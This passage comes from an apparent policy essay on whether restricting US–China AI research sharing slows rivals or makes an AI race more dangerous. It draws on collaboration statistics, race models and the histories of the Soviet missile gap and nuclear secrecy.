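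*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about China, finding little or no loss of output among researchers there who had relied on American science. In the United States, however, researchers with Chinese names became 8 to 11 percent less productive and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

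These effects began around 2016, before the main policies, and reached Chinese Americans with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues think perceived hostility did more damage than any particular rule. If so, a government can't limit the harm from a restriction just by writing it narrowly.

The two findings about China may both be right. Aghion and colleagues studied people who lost American co-authors, while Flynn and colleagues studied people who used American research and could still read it. Glennon told Research & Development World that many studies have found lasting harm to scientists who lose a collaborator. People who work together pass on practical know-how that papers leave out, as the Corson panel argued.

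It is much less clear which country lost more. Aghion and colleagues think it was China, because 146,000 Chinese researchers had American collaborators in 2018 while 99,000 Americans had Chinese ones, and the loss per person was similar. Flynn and colleagues' results suggest the United States lost more. There is good evidence that suspicion of China slowed some American science, but weak evidence that it increased the American lead.

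Unlike in the life sciences, leading AI research happens in companies that don't depend on federal grants. But those companies do depend on foreign researchers. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covered 10,280 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS AI conference, according to ifeng's *Nearly 60% of the World's Top AI Talent Took First Degrees in China* (2026). Nearly 60 percent had taken their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. Of the NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, 69 percent now work there, up from 57 percent in 2022.

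Better jobs in China could explain much of that rise. But if American restrictions add to it, they change how many ideas each country finds. Suppose researchers who together find five ideas a year leave A for B. A then finds 55 and B finds 45, so if neither shares, A's lead grows by 10 ideas a year instead of 20.

### What American and Chinese AI researchers still share

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that this collaboration peaked in 2019. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that the two countries' collaboration on critical technologies in general peaked the same year, though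 the United States remains China's largest research partner.

Joint work between the US and China at the top of the field is rare but has not collapsed. In *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (WIRED, January 2026), Will Knight reported that 141 of 5,290 papers from the latest NeurIPS had authors from institutions in both countries. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497, so the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

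Knight had an OpenAI coding model write scripts that searched each paper's author list for American and Chinese institutions, then checked as many results as he could by hand. Because the scripts looked for institutions rather than nationalities, a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and an American at MIT doesn't count as a collaboration between the countries, while a paper by a student who lists both a Chinese university and an American one might.

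The same analysis found that researchers in the two countries also use each other's models. Meta's Llama was important to 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors at American ones. Together, these 169 papers outnumber those with joint authors. This exchange could continue under a rule against co-authorship but would gradually end under a rule against releasing weights.

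Joint papers may also be unusually good. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reports that they have more impact than papers from either country alone. However, strong researchers probably find it easier to attract foreign partners, so collaboration may not be the reason.

The foundation that runs the NeurIPS conference is based in San Diego and has to obey American sanctions law. On 23 March 2026, it published a handbook saying that it would not review or publish papers from sanctioned institutions, with a link to a broad government database. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the rule would have shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. The organisers reversed it four days later and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

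NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only people and organisations on a narrower sanctions list, and anyone affiliated with them. American law forbids providing them with services, and the NeurIPS foundation counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. Sanctions law can therefore keep a paper out of an American conference because of who wrote it, even though export law lets Americans send a published paper anywhere.

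The damage persisted after the reversal. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had stopped funding travel to the conference, and it still refused to count papers accepted there in 2026 when assessing scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would hurt their careers. Chinese scientific bodies also began asking the organisers of domestic conferences how their events could become more competitive.

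Fear affects Americans too. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". Another professor, at a leading public university, said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

### What frontier developers no longer publish

A state can block only the sharing that would otherwise have happened, and frontier developers no longer share much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or training time for several of their largest systems. In June, The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging AI researchers to stay out of big technology companies and publish openly, partly because frontier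 developers were publishing less.

Public AI research as a whole has kept growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014. Much of this work comes from universities, so a ban on publication would mainly affect academics, who have fewer secrets of commercial or military value.

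American companies' secrecy also changes the earlier arithmetic. In the example without duplicates, suppose that A's companies already hide 40 of their 60 ideas while B publishes all 40 of its ideas. A can use 100 ideas and B can use 60, so A's lead grows by 40 a year. If A's government bans the sharing of the other 20, B has only its own 40 ideas and A's lead grows by 60 a year. But if B responds with its own ban, A has only its own 60 ideas and its lead grows by 20 a year, half as fast as before either government acted.

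The United States is in a position somewhat like A's. Chinese companies still publish many of their methods and weights, and Stanford HAI finds that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The Chinese government could also retaliate easily by replacing its planned automatic licence for open releases with a real review.

The example treats a country as a single researcher, which makes A look better off than a real country would be. American companies also hide their ideas from each other, so the United States as a whole can't use all of them.

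### Why the effect may be small

Even a large loss of ideas might not slow AI very much, because developers also make progress by using more computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year. If this buys four times as much computing power for research each year, and better algorithms keep halving the amount needed for the same performance every eight months, the company's effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year.

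Suppose a breakdown in sharing slows algorithmic progress by a fifth, which is A's loss when a third of the ideas are duplicates. Effective computing power would still grow about ninefold a year. Measured in doublings, overall progress would be only about 9 percent slower. The effect could be larger, since some of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers rather than research.

Algorithmic progress at frontier companies comes partly from their own unpublished work, which restrictions on international sharing don't affect. A developer that relies mainly on such work would lose little if foreign researchers stopped sharing their papers.

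AI-run research could reduce the loss further by making duplicates more common. In the extreme case, A's agents find all 40 of B's ideas and 20 more. A then loses nothing by restricting sharing, while B loses 20 ideas out of 60. But B's agents would be searching too, and if they found most of A's ideas, the restriction would protect very little.

The main reason to doubt that the effect is small is that progress depends heavily on rare breakthroughs. A developer might lose almost nothing from a year without foreign papers, unless one of them introduced an advance as important as the transformer. Averages like the 9 percent above do not reflect this risk, and evidence from the First World War suggests that most of the damage comes from losing access to the very best work.

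### Whether safety research loses more

Safety research probably depends more on sharing than capability research does. A frontier company can improve its models with its own chips, data and staff. Many of the people who look for faults in those models work at universities and non-profits, where they can study a model's inner workings only if somebody publishes the weights.

Researchers have made wide use of Meta's openly released Llama models. The position paper *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Llama to develop safety tools, including methods for interpreting models and defences against users who try to bypass safeguards. Developers later applied several of these tools to closed frontier models. The paper argues for forcing companies to release small models, so it may emphasise the benefits.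 It also reports about 15,800 citations of the original Llama paper, which suggests that most research building on Llama had aims other than safety.

Companies also seem more willing to publish about safety than about their training methods. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 180 OpenAI publications and 424 of its web articles from 2015 to 2025, and found that words about safety and risk dominated both. Word counts don't measure how useful the papers were, and a company may discuss safety partly to improve its image. But if much of what frontier developers still publish is about safety, a general ban on sharing would block a lot of safety work.

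Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, which could make up for some of the work they lose to the restrictions. Suppose that a dangerous level of AI is five years away, and that restrictions slow capability research by 5 percent and safety research by 25 percent. The dangerous AI then arrives after about five years and three months, by which time safety researchers have done about four years' worth of work at their old pace, instead of five. They would get more done before it arrives only if the restrictions slowed capability research by a larger percentage than safety research.

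Nobody has measured those percentages, and they would depend on what the government restricts. Limits on joint work with China would do fairly little direct harm to safety research, because most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Restrictions on open weights would probably do much more harm, because outside researchers in both countries would lose the models they experiment on. Requiring an export licence for unpublished training methods would do the least harm, because few safety researchers outside the companies see those methods.

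## Whether restrictions make an AI race more dangerous

A restriction that slows AI research can still make a disaster more likely if it makes either country less careful with the models it builds. Supporters of a national lead expect more care, because a longer lead gives the leading country more time for testing. Critics expect the rival to resent the restriction and take bigger risks to catch up. Both effects could happen at once, so the result depends on which is larger.

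### The lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

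A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two states are racing, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, because it has to make up the gap by cutting precautions.
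2. Winning in this way is worth almost s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
3. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader loses the race if it chooses a safety level above D/e. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the top team.

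They assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but the third step depends only on how the follower feels about losing. If the United States is ahead, how careful American developers can be depends partly on how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory.

A restriction on research may raise both D and e. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
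|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After, if enmity grows more | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| After, if the lead grows more | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |

A restriction makes the race safer only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. In the second row, the lead grows by half but enmity doubles, so the race becomes more dangerous. In the third row, the lead doubles and enmity grows by half, so the race becomes safer.

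Much therefore depends on how hostile the follower already is. If Chinese leaders' enmity is at 0.9, it can rise by only about 11 percent before reaching the maximum of 1, and almost any useful restriction would make the race safer. If it is at 0.3, a restriction could triple it. A supporter of tight controls can accept the model and argue that relations are already about as bad as they can get.

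The formula also implies that a longer lead adds no safety once D is as large as e, because the leader can already choose complete safety. And if the team in second place is another American company, a ban on sharing research with China doesn't change D, because D is then the gap between two American companies.

Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects, but they don't estimate how much it would help. Sharing capability research would also shorten the lead, so it would make the race less dangerous only if it reduced enmity by a larger percentage than it reduced the lead.

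### When rivals know each other's progress

A government that stops its researchers from publishing, or keeps its best models private, also leaves its rival less sure how far ahead that government is. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this ignorance can make a race safer. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's, as in the calculation above.

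They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, so when μ is large, skill usually decides the race. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
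| μ = 1, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now have a much better idea of where they stand, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns.

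In those columns, openness is safer when μ is 1 and secrecy is safer when μ is 2. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so a reckless team wins only when both are weak. If they know everything, they take risks whenever they are close in capability. As μ grows, the teams become much less likely to both be weak than to be close. These figures don't account for the damage secrecy can do to the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

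The state with the highest score always wins in this model, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number, m, called decisiveness. The chance that a state wins is 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is its score minus its rival's. With a gap of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. When m is low, extra speed barely improves a state's chances, so the state has little reason to give up safety for it. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

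Luck also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. Two states that learn they are far apart in the race will compete less, while two that learn they are close may drop most of their precautions. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was safer when m was below about 6, where luck matters more, and secrecy was safer above that. As luck comes to matter more, two states in a close and open race quickly restore their precautions because cutting them no longer wins the race. Weak states respond more slowly under secrecy.

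Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should reveal their progress early, while results are uncertain, and that secrecy becomes safer in the last stages or in a well-understood field. Frontier AI is hard to place between these cases. More computing power improves models fairly predictably, which makes the race look decisive, but a company with fewer chips can still find a method that removes much of its rival's lead, as DeepSeek nearly did with R1. Governments act on how decisive they believe the race is, so exaggerated claims that victory is near could make it more dangerous.

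In one version of the model, the loser can cause a disaster too. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since American and Chinese companies both keep releasing powerful models.

They also distinguish two sources of enmity: existing hostility and the harm that losing would do to a state's security. States rarely cut corners on a new fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do little harm to their security. Restrictions could add to the hostility, and officials' argument for them, that AI will decide who dominates the world, could make losing seem more harmful.

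The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have less to fear from coming second in the AGI race, whatever the United States did about exports.

Both models make important simplifications. They assume that states choose their safety level once, that their capabilities don't change, and that a disaster harms everyone equally. They also assume that any increase in safety always reduces speed by the same amount. States in the models can't choose to spy, bluff or publish, although real governments do all three.

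### How safety knowledge can encourage risk-taking

Under a policy of sharing safety research and withholding capability research, these models support the sharing less than one might expect. Suppose that in the dangerous case above, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, a new method halves the speed lost for each unit of safety. If both states have the method, the same algebra gives the leader a safety level of 0.75 instead of 0.375. If only the leader has it, the leader can maintain complete safety, because the follower would have to give up far more precautions to overtake it.

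Keeping the method secret is better here only because the follower never wins the race, so its precautions never matter. If luck affects who wins, the follower sometimes wins, and then everyone is better off if it has the method.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a different problem by modelling a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, passing through three levels of knowledge, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe, so a state benefits from waiting if the other side waits too. When several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues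 analyse the safest, so their results describe the best case.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses it. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both use it straight away. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a technology they had been avoiding, an effect called risk compensation. Further safety improvements would reduce the total risk, since both states would already be using the technology.

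When enmity is higher, states are willing to use more dangerous versions of a technology even without safety improvements, so safety research is more likely to help. Surprisingly, this makes sharing it with a bitter rival more promising than sharing it with a milder one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until further work can reduce the danger substantially. One of their examples is fully autonomous weapons, which major armies have avoided for fear of terrible mistakes. A slightly more reliable version might persuade an army to start using them.

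Anthropic's releases in 2026 are a possible commercial example of safeguards leading to wider release. In April, the company limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that made the wider release acceptable to the company, but that users could reportedly bypass. One case can't show whether the total risk rose, and many developers release their strongest models quickly with or without such safeguards. Better safety methods should simply make those releases safer.

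Stafford and colleagues also argue that a longer lead is not always safer. A follower that is far behind may give up, and one that has caught up can be patient. The most dangerous follower is behind, desperate not to lose, and still capable enough to win by taking risks. It deploys a technology it doesn't fully understand, when a little more knowledge would have let it reach the same performance more safely. The leader may then take more risks to end the race first.

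Under certain conditions, a single comparison determines whether the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie. The gap is more dangerous if enmity multiplied by the chance that the follower's existing technology works is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, enmity is 0.4 and the follower's technology has a 60 percent chance of working. The product is 0.24, so the follower waits. If a restriction doubles enmity but doesn't affect the technology, the product rises to 0.48 and the follower gambles. If the restriction also halves the chance that the technology works, the product stays at 0.24, so the follower still waits.

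In this model, the worst restrictions are therefore those that offend a rival without weakening it much. This is a serious objection to the current restrictions, because Chinese developers have usually been only three to ten months behind American ones despite chip controls and company secrecy.

A government might still be able to bargain with the knowledge it withholds. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that rivals can sometimes avoid a dangerous race through a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. A government could offer such a deal only if its law and politics allowed it to relax its restrictions.

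### What secrecy did to American estimates of Soviet missiles

In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, a "missile gap". The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many missiles it would deploy.

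| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Even the last estimate was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961 and the United States had 40.

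In an internal review that the CIA (1970) kept for its official history, the analyst Howard Stoertz put most of the blame on Soviet secrecy. American agencies could follow missile tests, but they couldn't see the factories or watch most of the territory where missiles might be. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean no missiles had been deployed. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them and the threat seemed too important to leave out.

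Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would decide they were too far behind to catch up and stop competing. But the Americans couldn't check the claim, and they built missiles faster. Credible information about how many missiles the Soviets really had might have prevented this faster buildup, but Khrushchev had good reason not to provide it, because it would also have exposed Soviet weakness.

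According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, new aerial and satellite photography helped correct the mistake. But the Air Force's intelligence chief still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers and expected them to have 250 by mid-1963. His dissent appears in the September estimate, which is reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

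In the race model, a leader that overestimates its rival can do more harm than one that underestimates it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.4. If it knows its lead, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If it thinks it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. If it thinks it is ahead by 0.4, it chooses complete safety, but the follower then wins with a safety level just below 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30 percent.

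By the leader's own scoring, losing to a fairly careful rival (about 0.25 points) is better than winning recklessly (about 0.42). An intelligence officer may see it differently, because governments are more likely to punish officers who missed a threat than those who exaggerated one.

The missile gap is imperfect evidence about technology races, partly because it concerned the number of missiles more than the safety of a new invention. Overestimates of Soviet ICBMs also can't fully explain the American buildup. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, and most of that growth came after the September 1961 estimate had corrected the error. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the overestimates either, because British analysts made better estimates from much the same raw intelligence. American analysts later made the opposite error. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that,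 in their 1960s projections, they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it, and tests of AI's abilities are imprecise. Rendall et al. expect governments to disagree about who is ahead.

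American officials can download an open Chinese model and test it. If Chinese developers keep their best models private, as Anthropic says they have begun to do, those officials will have to rely more on guesses about what the models can do. But AI companies, unlike Soviet missile makers, want customers, so they advertise their results and let people use their products. The danger of another missile gap, in which the US overestimates its rival, is probably greatest for models that companies use only for their own research.

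### Recent evidence on racing and care

American politics offers some evidence that fear of a rival weakens safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to stay ahead of China, but the ban didn't become law.

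The race model predicts this when a rival seems close, but companies had other reasons to oppose regulation, and China gave them a convenient argument. Abiri thinks the argument persists partly because it suits technology companies. It also doesn't show that restrictions on research make things worse. A supporter of restrictions could reply that politicians would worry less about regulation if the lead were longer.

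Abiri disputes an assumption shared by all three race models, that safety slows a developer down. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that well-designed oversight can make development smoother. If he is right, some precautions don't slow development, and both countries should take them however hostile they are to each other. But this can't be true of every precaution, since a company that delays a finished model for five months of tests gets it to market five months later.

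Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and advised the United States not to provoke it. In terms of the race model, they think China's enmity is well below its maximum, so restrictions could raise it a lot. People who want a longer lead tend to assume it is already near its maximum. This disagreement about Chinese intentions probably matters more to the policy than any disagreement about the mathematics.

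Rendall and colleagues also describe a danger that the models leave out, which is that a state might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as states have done before. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looks harmless, but think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. A government that would risk nuclear war to avoid coming second may be close to that point.

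### Beijing's response to Amodei

The best-documented Chinese reaction to a proposal for a longer American lead followed Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier. Amodei asked Washington to withhold chips from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Within two days, China's commerce ministry made its charge of "technological hegemony". Stan points out that the ministry reacted as if the American government, not the head of one company, had written the essay.

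The state-run Global Times published similar objections from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal hostile and pointed out that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead over China while expecting to need its cooperation eventually. The difficulty is real, because Chinese officials see only the measures against them and have no guarantee that American companies will use the extra lead to slow down safely, as Amodei intends.

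Their reaction is still weak evidence that restrictions raise the kind of enmity that matters here. The ministry objects to most American technology controls, and Amodei's requests were mainly about chips, not scientific papers. Chinese leaders also kept talking, and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue later that month. The export controls the ministry proposed in October could be retaliation, imitation or an independent policy.

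### What would show that controls raise enmity

In the race models, enmity is a willingness to accept a greater chance of a shared disaster to stop a rival from winning, so evidence of enmity has to come from choices about risk. Angry statements are weak evidence because a government gives up very little by making them. Higher Chinese spending on chips and laboratories wouldn't be enough either, because a country that loses a foreign supplier has to replace it even if it bears no grudge.

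Several changes would be more convincing:

- Chinese regulators shorten or waive safety checks soon after a new American control, and tell developers that the control is the reason.
- Chinese developers cut back testing in the fields that the United States restricts, but not in similar fields that it leaves open.
- China suspends safety talks when a control begins and resumes them when it ends.
- American developers test their models less even though their measured lead has grown.

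The last item follows from the formula. Since the leader's safety is D/e, a longer lead should produce more care unless enmity has also risen. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while safety fell from 0.5 to 0.375, enmity must have doubled. In practice, fiercer competition between American companies could also lower safety despite a longer lead, so researchers would have to compare periods when that competition was about equally strong.

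If Chinese developers kept testing as carefully as before while controls tightened, or if cooperation on safety deepened, that would count against the theory that restrictions make an AI race more dangerous. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen went ahead three days after the United States tightened its chip rules in November. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the meeting required neither side to give up anything valuable.

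The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days, too short a time for a developer to change how it tests its models. Its clear start and end dates would otherwise make it useful to study. A control that lasts for years would be a better test. If China adopts its draft catalogue, researchers could also look for the same effects in the United States.

Internal government documents could be better evidence than any of these comparisons, because they record what officials feared and which risks they accepted as a result. But they may be released too late to help. The CIA wrote its review of the missile gap in 1968 but did not release it until 2005.

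## Nuclear secrecy and what it did to the arms race

The United States has kept the science of nuclear weapons secret for longer than any government has withheld any other science. Physicists began the secrecy to keep fission research from Nazi Germany, and in 1946 Congress made the whole subject secret by law. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) follows this secrecy from the 1930s to the end of the Cold War, doubts that it made anyone much safer.

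### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was now in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions for five years. He feared a German bomb and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

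Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication a basic duty of scientists. In March, both men took part in experiments showing that each fission releases about two neutrons. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi then went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

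Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Paris at the end of the month. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but withhold the papers from publication. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Participating physicists would therefore keep credit for their own work and access to one another's.

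The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed, as did a group in Washington working on fission. Niels Bohr of Denmark doubted that a bomb was practical or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed too.

Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused to join the pact to withhold results. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his team might also lose the money it needed for research on nuclear power. The team expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. It had also read in a mistaken news release that the Washington group had already announced the French team's main result.

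Szilard still wanted Columbia to stay silent. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to join, because the Americans could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless and let the papers appear, so nobody found out whether Szilard's plan would have worked.

On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began official research. Joliot's team alone, by refusing to withhold its results, had defeated a secrecy agreement that most of the important laboratories supported. Secrecy might not have delayed the research for long, since German physicists knew about fission and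 could have done the same experiment.

### Graphite, plutonium and a telling silence

The physicists had more success keeping results secret in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

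Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Secrecy may have mattered less than that suggests. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the error to impurities, but the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. The historian David Holloway adds in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the physicist Werner Heisenberg asked the German armaments minister for so little money in 1942 that the minister decided the scientists weren't serious. Secrecy also misled scientists from friendly countries. British and French teams hadn't seen Fermi's result, so they regarded carbon as an unlikely choice and worked with heavy water too.

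Authors also didn't always know which results were dangerous. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that might undergo fission. Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley team's discovery of the first step in that process, which the team hadn't connected with fission.

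Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists. The committee released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones to a few researchers, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission, without government involvement. Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that this system gradually became the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The system's founders had expected it to be temporary.

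The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American journals, found nothing new on nuclear physics and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped start Britain's bomb research, wrote in The New York Review of Books (1995) that the letter may not have made a difference by itself. By then Soviet intelligence had obtained a secret British report saying that a bomb was feasible, though the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small research project that September.

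Flyorov could learn from the absence of published fission research only that there was something to look for. OpenAI's rivals learned the same thing from the release of o1. A frontier developer could give a similar clue if it stopped publishing on one promising subject, but most now withhold so much research that a new gap would be hard to notice.

### Knowledge that is secret from its creation

After the war, American officials disagreed about whether to control nuclear knowledge or nuclear material. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 favoured international control of uranium and predicted that the knowledge would spread. The United States offered the Soviet Union a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, but the Soviets rejected its conditions. Congress chose to control the knowledge rather than rely on international control of the material.

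The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called "restricted data". *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's book, explains that it covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States or to help a foreign country could face life imprisonment or death.

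Officials normally have to classify information before it becomes secret, but restricted data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret." If a similar law covered AI, the five researchers' method would have been secret as soon as they thought of it, even though their company had paid for the work. The government can still classify nuclear weapons information that private citizens produce on their own, and Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that it last did so in 2001.

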